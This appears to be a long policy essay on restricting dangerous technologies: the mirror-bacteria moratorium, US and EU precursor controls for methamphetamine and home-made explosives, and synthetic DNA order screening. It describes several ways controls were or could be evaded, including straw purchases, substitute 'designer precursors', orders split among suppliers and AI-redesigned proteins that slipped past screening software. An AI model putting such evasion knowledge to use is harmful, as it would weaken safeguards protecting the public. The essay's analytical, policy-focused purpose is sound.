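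Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered the body through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It would struggle to use some foods, but foods without handedness are common enough to feed it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

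Nobody has observed any of this in a living mirror organism. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues reject the usual way of settling such a question, which is to build the organism and test it in a sealed laboratory, because laboratories have accidents and somebody could remove the safeguards from a deliberately weakened strain. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could spread them across whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should make mirror organisms without strong evidence of safety.

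### Why this moratorium has held so far

The restraint began with scientists who had research of their own to give up. Kate Adamala, the paper's lead author, had been one of four lead scientists on a mirror-cell project funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the co-authors believe no researchers are now pursuing mirror bacteria. They know the field well, but they would be unlikely to know about a secret programme.

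Mint attributes the success to five conditions. Edited embryos meet far fewer of them.

| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Edited embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that nobody could contain the harm | Broad agreement, though without a direct test | No; the harm would fall on the children and their descendants |
| No commercial money | None known | Several start-ups |
| A small field | A few laboratories | Many gene-editing laboratories and fertility clinics |
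| No state racing to be first | None known | None known |
| Pioneers willing to stop | Several have stopped | Some called for a moratorium, but He Jiankui went ahead |

The size of the field matters most for enforcement. If 20 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had an independent 1% chance of ignoring the norm, the chance that at least one would ignore it would be about 18%. With 500 laboratories, it would be above 99%, even if the average scientist were just as responsible.

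No one can make mirror bacteria yet. Adamala and colleagues estimate that creating mirror life is at least a decade away, and other estimates run to 30 years. Chemists can make mirror DNA about a thousand letters long, while the smallest genome that has kept a laboratory bacterium alive has about half a million. No one has built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, only the strongest actors can complete a task with so many hard steps, and in this field most of those actors need grants, journals and university posts.

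The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria offer much less of an advantage because they could kill their maker's own crops and citizens. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, warns that some actors might still try to create them, because they reject the science, trust their own safeguards or believe that they could control the organism as a weapon.

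### From a norm to funding rules

The warning led to an unusual amount of official activity, given that nobody can make mirror bacteria, but none of the bodies involved can punish a laboratory. The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed that year, and Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and that the UN's scientific advisory board called in 2026 for clear "red lines". A further conference met in Singapore in September 2026.

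The US government can enforce controls on mirror-organism research up to a point. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and a footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the ban, and each year reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed instructions.

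The policy reaches further than a plain funding ban. An institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its research against the policy's definitions and report risky projects that others fund. An institution without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, though failing to do so could count against it if it later applies for funds. Private firms that take no federal money are therefore still not bound, fifty years after Asilomar. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new statute.

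Foreign laboratories are a harder problem. Kalra and colleagues argue that the United States should work with China first, share its risk assessments openly, and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Such unconditional promises are rare in arms control, but this one makes sense because a country could not defend itself against mirror bacteria by making its own.

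### Controlling the supplies early

To avoid relying on promises alone, Adamala and colleagues want to make sure that anyone who tries to build a mirror bacterium faces several difficult, slow and expensive steps. They propose preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They also suggest that governments consider monitoring purchases of short strands of mirror DNA and RNA, and of mirror nucleosides, the building blocks of those strands.

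Sellers of these products can spot a suspicious buyer more easily than the firms that sold centrifuge parts to Khan's network could. They have few customers, mostly known research groups or drug companies, so an unfamiliar buyer with a large order would stand out. Screening mirror orders would resemble screening ordinary DNA orders, except that the screener would not have to pick out a few dangerous sequences from a huge legitimate trade. If governments set up the checks before the technology works, no established industry will have to change its habits.

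However, the choke point could weaken. Kalra and colleagues describe the materials as globally available and the scientific skills as widely distributed, and they expect few reliable warning signs. A skilled chemistry group could make some building blocks instead of buying them. Successful mirror-image medicines would bring more suppliers, lower prices and many more legitimate orders, making a suspicious order easier to hide. Inspectors would then learn little from checking simple ingredients, and regulators would have to control the large, complex parts that only someone building a cell needs.

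### The case for mirror molecules

Researchers who use mirror molecules for medicine object to limits on work that falls well short of creating a mirror organism. The body's enzymes break down ordinary proteins and RNA, often within minutes, but can hardly break down the mirror versions, so a mirror drug could last much longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. Making such drugs doesn't require a living mirror cell. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and founder of a drug company, told Nature that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

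Adamala and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend no new restrictions on mirror drugs or on most research into synthetic cells, and argue that chemists can make any useful mirror molecule without mirror bacteria. The dispute is about the steps between this research and a living mirror bacterium. Evans (2025) complains that the Science article hardly explains where acceptable research ends. A loose reading would let scientists develop every component until the last step was almost trivial, while a strict one would forbid anything that might one day help to build a mirror bacterium, which could stifle much of biochemistry.

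The work of Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, shows how hard the boundary is to draw. Smithsonian Magazine describes his effort to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could produce mirror proteins for drug discovery, and perhaps enzymes that break down plastic. Zhu has warned that mirror molecules could be toxic or become lasting pollutants. A working mirror ribosome would also make it much easier to produce the full set of mirror proteins that Adamala and colleagues want to keep out of reach.

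A ban on mirror ribosomes could therefore delay or prevent new medicines, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice almost nothing. The ribosome ban would also be harder to enforce, because the scientists who gave up mirror cells did so after becoming convinced of the danger, while Zhu and others with a medical goal have not been convinced that their own work should stop. However, signatories of a later joint statement against mirror life wrote in Think Global Health that they doubted anyone could stop a determined attacker once the technology was feasible. On that view, some of the enabling work has to be restricted while few people are doing it.

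## Chemicals for drugs and bombs: control through suppliers

Governments try to control thousands of hidden makers of illegal drugs and bombs through the smaller number of visible companies that sell the chemicals. Funding rules and professional norms don't reach these makers, because they don't apply for grants or sign joint statements. But they have to buy chemicals, and most of the sellers have a legitimate business to protect. Customer checks for synthetic DNA and rented computing power are based on the same idea. The best evidence on how well it works comes from methamphetamine, because the United States restricted its precursors several times and at different points in the supply chain.

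### Two suppliers and half the market

In the early 1990s many American methamphetamine producers relied on a decongestant that dealers diverted from the legal trade. Distributors of some tablets did not have to keep records of their sales until the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993 ended the exemption. The act also allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent, which is hard to prove because a distributor can nearly always claim to have believed the customer. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide.

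Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared drug prices, purity, and effects on users before and after the closures. They took prices and purity from DEA records of drug purchases and seizures. For the effects on users, they relied mainly on California, which had data on hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of people under arrest.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
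|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

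Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. The fall in purity matters as much as the rise in price, because a gram at 20% purity contains less than a quarter as much of the drug as a gram at 90%.

A coincidence can look like an effect in a before-and-after comparison, and because the two suppliers served the whole country, there was no unaffected state to use as a control. But the changes were large and sudden, interrupted a period of growth, and appeared in separate hospital, clinic and police records. Drug figures in papers from Santa Cruz County (1998) are consistent with this account. Methamphetamine-related emergencies rose in the first half of 1995 and fell in the second, when local epidemiologists reported shortages in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The total for 1995 was no higher than for 1994, so yearly figures alone would not have shown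 most of the disruption.

Judged by price alone, the action had failed after four months, but hospital admissions were still below their earlier level. If admissions halved at once and then climbed back in a straight line over 18 months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a real gain in public health from closing two firms. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime, even though felony methamphetamine arrests fell by half.

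The size of the effect depended on how few suppliers there were. Dobkin and Nicosia concluded that the success came from "a highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted by Shostack in *It's hard to change a market*). They doubted that the DEA could easily repeat it with cocaine or heroin, which have less centralised sources. The public health researcher Harold Pollack welcomed their paper because evidence on attempts to disrupt drug supply is rare (Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*).

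### Cold medicine behind the counter

Even with the large distributors under pressure, small producers could still get the decongestant from cold medicines sold in ordinary shops. Oklahoma restricted these medicines in 2004, many states followed in 2005, and a federal law took effect in 2006. Shops had to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, limit how much each customer bought, check identity documents and keep a log. Control now depended on staff at tens of thousands of shops, whereas the DEA's action in 1995 had been against two firms.

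States adopted their limits at different times, so economists could compare states that had limits with states that did not yet have them. The limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. But methamphetamine consumption and drug-related arrests did not change measurably, which suggests that users got the drug from producers elsewhere.

Some small producers stayed in business by having other people buy for them, each within the legal limit. Many states responded by linking the shops' logs electronically, so that a purchase in one shop counted against the limit in the others. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. The economists Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. They concluded that a prescription rule can reduce the number of small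 laboratories, but they found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine. They expect little change in use, since a serious shortage would have raised the price and production may simply move out of state.

Closing small laboratories is useful even if users take as much of the drug as before, because a kitchen laboratory can burn down a house, poison the children who live there and leave the building contaminated for the next tenant. But the limits also make people with colds queue, show an identity card or pay for a doctor's appointment. Whether the limits succeeded depends on whether legislators wanted fewer laboratories or less methamphetamine.

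### The large producers

Small laboratories only ever supplied part of the methamphetamine market. The DEA's undated page *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States* describes motorcycle gangs and other independent groups as the traditional American suppliers. It contrasts them with the organisations that smuggled the drug into the country from Mexico and also dominated the production and trafficking of other drugs in Mexico. Organisations of this size can buy chemicals wholesale through international trade, so limits on what one customer may buy in a pharmacy don't affect them, except by removing some small competitors.

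Mexico tightened its precursor rules in the late 2000s, and large producers turned to chemicals that the rules covered less well. American supply then grew far beyond its earlier level. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*, a study of three East Coast cities, cites DEA data showing that methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania increased by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023, and links increased trafficking to lower prices and stronger drugs. Nationally, overdose deaths involving methamphetamine rose from 547 in 1999 to 32,537 in 2021. Neither series measures supply precisely, because seizures also depend on police effort and many of the people who died had also taken fentanyl, but the figures are not compatible with a lasting shortage.

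The retail limits can't be blamed for all of this growth, because the Mexican organisations were already large and might have undercut domestic producers on price anyway. The American evidence does support the conclusion that retail limits removed amateur producers without keeping the drug from users.

Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, where many small producers supplied an established methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports no clear fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings linked to precursor rules there. However, organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the trade. Rules that make chemicals harder to get favour criminal organisations over hobbyists because criminal organisations have better connections.

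### Disputed results

Researchers had published 26 quantitative studies of drug-precursor controls by 2023, 20 of them about the United States. The studies covered 37 interventions, of which 14 had an effect and 23 did not. The effects included a doubling of the price, a 40% fall in purity and a 43% fall in the number of people who had used the drug in the past month. They lasted from a few months to seven years, compared with 18 months in the 1995 case. Controls tended to fail when they targeted chemicals that producers were not using or operations too small to matter, or when suppliers found new sources and routes.

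Researchers study the controls for which they have data, so these counts don't show how likely a government's next rule is to succeed. Many of the favourable results also come from one team. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies by James K. Cunningham (not the Cunningham of the Mississippi study) and his colleagues. The studies associate precursor rules with lower drug purity, fewer seizures, and less demand for treatment and hospital care. Seizures can fall because there is less of the drug on the market or because there is less policing, so the declines in purity and hospital admissions are stronger evidence of an effect.

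The economist D'Este disputes the view that retail limits did little more than close laboratories. He argues that they also kept the methamphetamine epidemic from growing and reduced the abuse of hard drugs, and he estimates that a 10% fall in the number of laboratories reduces crime by 2% to 3%. By that estimate, a 36% fall in laboratories would mean roughly 7% to 11% less crime. This is hard to reconcile with unchanged consumption unless, as D'Este argues, the small laboratories served a separate group of users who could not easily switch to imported methamphetamine. If he is right, the limits did more good in the places where amateurs were selling than national figures can show.

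### Europe's rules on explosives precursors

Drug makers need a steady supply of chemicals, so a shortage of a few months costs them money and reduces drug use while it lasts. A bomber may need to buy only once and can wait until the shortage is over. But few people planning a home-made bomb have an international organisation to import chemicals for them. They are more like the amateur drug makers whom the retail limits on cold medicine did affect.

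The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bans members of the public from buying, importing, owning or using certain chemicals above a set concentration. A country may issue licences for some of them, up to a higher limit. Before issuing one, its authorities must consider the applicant's need for the chemical, the alternatives, any criminal record and the storage arrangements. Farmers, tradespeople and other professional users do not need a licence, but the seller must check who they are, what their business is and what they want the chemical for.

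Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, including attempted purchases they refused. This duty covers more chemicals than the ban. A transaction may be suspicious if the customer cannot explain the intended use or refuses to prove who they are. Every country must run a contact point that takes these reports around the clock, so sellers do not have to work out which police department is responsible.

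Countries have made different choices within these rules. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 countries, including Norway, with an outright ban and eight with licences, which in Portugal cover a single substance. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain name the law but not the type of system. A buyer facing a ban at home could look for a seller in a country with licences, which is one reason the regulation also forbids bringing in or possessing the chemicals without permission.

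An earlier regulation, from 2013, had not been enough. After it took effect, terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris (2015), Brussels (2016) and Lyon (2019), and twice in Britain in 2017, according to the European Commission. *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017), the European Parliament's summary of the Commission's first review, reports that Europol still counted such explosives among terrorists' preferred weapons in 2016. After the Paris and Brussels attacks, the Commission concluded that precursors "remained too easily available". Its 2017 report also found that governments and companies had trouble applying the rules, and that the people enforcing them needed more capacity.

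The stricter regulation has applied since February 2021. The Commission had to evaluate it by February 2026, held a public consultation in the spring of 2025 and was still working on the evaluation that November. Even careful evaluators will struggle to show whether the rules prevent attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose that home-made explosives appear in one major attack a year on average, and that attacks are independent. If a new rule had no effect, there would still be a 12% chance of two or fewer attacks in five years, which would make the rule look successful. If the rule halved the rate, there would be an 11% chance of five or more attacks, and evaluators could wrongly conclude that it had failed. Refused sales and reports to the police are easier to count, but they measure sellers' activity and don't show how many bombs that activity prevents.

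### A warning that nobody followed up

On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb in Oslo and guns on the island of Utøya. In late 2010 Norwegian customs was taking part in Global Shield, an international operation to track trade in explosives precursors. Breivik had made a small purchase from an online shop in Poland, and more than seven months before the attack customs passed his name to the security police on a list with dozens of others. The purchase was legal, and the police did not look into him in that time.

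Breivik had also registered a farming business, which gave him an ordinary reason to place larger orders. Any rule that is less strict with professionals than with the public has this weakness. The duty to check a professional's business and intended use is meant to address it, but while a seller can check that a farm exists, it is much harder to tell whether the farmer will use everything on the fields.

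The commission that investigated the attack reported in 2012 that the security police could have learned of Breivik beforehand if they had worked better and looked more broadly, but it found no grounds for saying that they could and should have prevented the attack. Had an officer checked the list in December 2010, they would have found a man with no serious criminal record and a small, lawful order. Nobody can say whether that would have led to surveillance or to a closed file, but the list could not help prevent the attack if no officer checked it.

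### The American programme that lapsed

The main American programme dealt more with stocks of dangerous chemicals than with sales to the public. The Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to stop terrorists from attacking sites that hold such chemicals or stealing from them. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's auditing office, the programme classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk. These had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors from CISA, the department's agency for protecting infrastructure, were supposed to visit every two years.

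The programme ended because Congress let its legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, Axios (2023) reported, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer break. CISA can no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Owners now decide for themselves how much security they need, and as of September 2026 Congress had not restored the authority.

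Chemical plants cannot check staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist themselves, because only the government has the list. CISA was screening about 500,000 people when the programme ended, and it had identified 13 who were on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. The checks had cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 for each person identified. Being on the list does not prove that someone planned an attack, and the checks may have deterred people who never applied. Still, the checks cost little compared with the damage an insider could do at a large chemical plant.

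GAO recommended a voluntary version of these checks, but Homeland Security rejected the recommendation in August 2026, saying that the legal framework behind the old system no longer existed. CISA has also lost most of the staff who might have run a replacement. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and the agency cut most of its voluntary site assessments. Nobody knows how much less secure the facilities have become, because CISA has not assessed the effect and, GAO found, no longer keeps the old inspection data in a reliable form.

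### When control through suppliers works

Control through suppliers depends most on there being few of them. Closing two firms that provide more than half of a chemical removes that share of the supply, but closing two of 1,000 equal-sized firms would remove only 0.2%. The advantage of having few suppliers can shrink, because buyers who lose a large supplier tend to spread their orders over several smaller ones. A second round of closures would then remove less of the supply than the first.

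For these controls to work, producers must also have few substitutes for the controlled chemicals. European legislators are trying to deal with "designer precursors", chemicals that producers adopt because they are not yet on any list of controlled substances. In November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules against them by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The draft would also make online marketplaces check a seller's authorisation before a listing appears. A ban on a whole family of chemicals is harder to evade than a ban on one, but it restricts more legitimate research, and the draft includes safeguards for such research.

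The last condition is that sellers report suspicious buyers and that somebody acts on the reports. Suppose that a share c of dangerous purchases goes through sellers who have to report, that these sellers notice and report a share r of them, and that the police follow up a share f of the reports in time. The police then get a chance to stop

c × r × f

of the dangerous purchases. If c is 80% and both r and f are 50%, the result is 20%. Following up every report would double it to 40% without any new duty for sellers. With no follow-up, as in Breivik's case, the result is zero however many sellers take part. More reports can even make things worse if they include so many harmless buyers that the police have less time for each.

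Sellers report most readily when a bad customer could ruin their business and the authorities are easy to reach. A distributor that depends on illegal drug makers for its income will not report them, so a government has to close it, as the DEA did in 1995. Chemical companies told GAO that they used to discuss weaknesses with officials they had known for years, without fear of a penalty. Since the staff cuts, they no longer know whom to contact.

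## Synthetic DNA: screening orders, machines and unregistered laboratories

A supplier of synthetic DNA can see from an order exactly which sequence the customer wants, whereas a chemical seller has to guess what a customer will make. The order is written in four letters, each standing for a nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA, and the supplier makes the corresponding molecules and ships them. Most customers are developing drugs or enzymes or doing basic research, but someone could also use the molecules to build a virus from its published sequence, without a sample. Scientists in New York did this with poliovirus in 2002, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Most laboratories buy their DNA instead of making it, so controls could be applied through suppliers.

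### How a supplier screens an order

The supplier's software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives, so a partial resemblance is not enough to flag an order. Under American rules from 2024, a stretch counted as a sequence of concern if it best matched a regulated pathogen or toxin. The rules exempted stretches identical to one in an unregulated organism, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

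The software makes this comparison for every short window along the order. A shorter window can catch smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence but produces more false alarms. With four possible letters at each position, two random ten-letter sequences have about a one in a million chance of being identical (1 in 4^10), which is far too high when the database holds billions of letters. At 50 letters the chance is about one in 10^30, so coincidence is no longer a problem. The remaining false alarms come mostly from genes that related organisms inherited from a common ancestor.

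The supplier also checks who the customer is. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests a verified institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address as a basic check. If the software raises an alarm, an expert examines the match and may ask the customer about the project. The supplier then fulfils, delays or refuses the order, and can report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

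Human review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening hardly changes, because each near-match takes up a well-paid employee's time. If a supplier receives a million orders, one of them malicious, and its software flags 1%, staff must review about 10,000 orders to find the malicious one, assuming the software flagged it. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed to drop human review and rely on an automated comparison with a list. Epstein and colleagues report that critics considered this less effective than many firms' existing practices, and the manufacturers withdrew the idea within months.

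For years screening was voluntary. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters. The piece was far too short to be dangerous, but the purchase embarrassed the industry. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen both sequences and customers. However, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that companies have kept separate lists of dangerous sequences, and that a customer refused by one company can hope another will not notice.

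### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which covers both DNA and RNA. It replaces a 2024 framework that President Trump, in May 2025, had told officials to revise or replace within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers could not be sure what to prepare for. A stricter stage of the old framework was due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not published the guidance needed to apply it.

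The new policy applies to everyone who receives federal money for life-science research, including those who receive it through another institution. They must use approved companies, called Adherent Suppliers, when they buy synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. To be approved, a supplier must run orders of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

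NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the new policy with the framework it replaced.

| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier complies | Mostly the supplier's own word | Verification and tests by NIST |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that verified software has not authorised |
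| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from the screening services |

Benchtop synthesizers needed a separate rule because their owners can make DNA without placing an order that anyone could screen. Under the policy, the machine itself does the check that a supplier would otherwise do. The policy allows some offline use, under conditions that NIST must verify.

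Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years, as under the July rules on high-risk research, which also cover mirror bacteria ("Moratoria among biologists"). One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to supervise their staff. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it.

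Officials will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. By then NIST must write the standards for screening and customer checks, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test the software and the suppliers by posing as attackers. Suppliers can't comply before NIST has verified some software, so a delay in verification would delay everything else. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding is certain, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report on the policy.

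### Buyers, suppliers and machines outside the policy

Like the July rules, the policy does not bind people without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American human-pathogen research is done without it. A supplier whose customers include both groups may decide to screen everyone, since it has already paid for the software, but NTI notes that nothing requires this. A supplier that sells only to private customers saves money by not screening.

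Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will extend screening to all their customers. This would make it harder for a lone attacker with professional training to obtain DNA. It would help most against someone who can build a virus but lacks the equipment to make long stretches of DNA.

Foreign suppliers have to comply only if they want to sell to American grantees. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules. It proposes adding DNA screening to the two governments' AI talks. Screening would be easier to discuss than limits on AI training because it places little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

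Gronvall points out that the policy also misses machines already in use, because it covers only new benchtop synthesizers. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines, and an owner who wants to avoid screening is unlikely to accept. The market is also spreading to more countries. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) announced distribution deals for one company's machine in Latin America, Japan and South Korea, where a rule attached to American grants reaches few buyers. The machine can make short pieces of DNA within hours, but these are much less dangerous than whole genes because joining them correctly takes skill and time.

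Gronvall also objects more broadly that scientists can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic sequence. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, wherever the pathogen came from.

### Orders divided among suppliers

Esvelt's main technical concern is that someone could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that none sees enough of it to become suspicious. The 50-nucleotide minimum makes this harder than the old 200-nucleotide minimum did, but not impossible.

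A tool from Ben-Gurion University in Israel addresses part of this problem. According to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, the tool examines an order as a whole and estimates how hard it would be to join the pieces into a known toxin gene. On the researchers' test data, it identified every disguised sequence without a false alarm. However, real orders are more varied than a test set, and the tool has no record of what the same customer has bought elsewhere.

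Someone has to see every company's orders to notice a sequence divided among them. The geneticist George Church proposed such a clearinghouse in 2004. It would have looked for related orders at other suppliers and alerted the police. But an order can reveal a drug company's next product, and customers don't want competitors or officials to see it. The new policy does part of what Church proposed, because screening services must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could connect them. Those authorities would still miss a divided sequence if none of its pieces were flagged.

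### How well screening has worked

Researchers at MIT, including Esvelt, tested suppliers by ordering fragments of a regulated virus in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments, which together would have been enough to reconstruct the virus. The suppliers that shipped included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested and 24 of the 25 non-members, so membership of the consortium made almost no difference.

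This is the most worrying evidence about voluntary screening, because the members had promised to check both the sequence and the customer. A determined group with the skill to assemble the fragments and produce a working virus from them would have had little trouble obtaining the DNA. That skill is considerable, so the result does not show that an amateur could have built the virus. It does support NIST's plan to test suppliers instead of trusting their own descriptions of what they do.

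AI has exposed a different weakness in screening software, which looks for resemblance to known threats. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while its function may stay the same. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported in Science that the software missed some redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses that the researchers worked only on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

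The researchers told the software makers before the public, and the makers released fixes before the paper appeared. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that the team considered most likely to work. Later tests with fragments of redesigned sequences gave less reassuring results, which varied by tool. Fixes help only if suppliers install them, and a small company using old software may not know it needs an update. NIST will have to repeat its tests as AI design tools improve.

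### A law for every supplier

Congress could close the gap for private buyers by regulating suppliers directly. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NIST would run a testing environment for screening tools. August Pfluger (Republican) and Chrissy Houlahan (Democrat) have a narrower bill in the House.

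NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and cover resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

This bill is unusual in having industry support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 manufacturers of synthetic DNA and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one. Many already pay for screening and lose business to competitors that don't, and a law would make those competitors pay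 for it too.

As with AI rules, the cost of compliance could favour big companies, but free software reduces this advantage. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) names three free and open-source tools, including SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, which was built for suppliers without in-house experts. Companies still have to pay for reviewing near-matches, which is a heavier burden for those with few staff.

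Even a good law would not make every supplier screen well. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that 90% of these catch a particular dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random then stops the order with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. A buyer who can try k suppliers, one after another, succeeds with probability

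1 − 0.72^k

if the suppliers' decisions are independent. One attempt gives the buyer a 28% chance, and five attempts give 81%. Screening alone would therefore only delay a patient buyer. But if every refusal led to a report and a prompt police visit, the buyer would have to succeed at the first attempt, and the chance would stay at 28%. As with explosives precursors ("Chemicals for drugs and bombs"), much depends on somebody following up the reports.

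The calculation also assumes that the buyer can't tell which suppliers are lax. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve that uncertainty, but federal grantees have to know which suppliers are approved. A list of approved suppliers also lets everyone else see which companies are missing from it.

### Rules abroad and the pull of the American market

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have chosen different approaches, though none of them has a binding rule in force.

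| Place | Instrument | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
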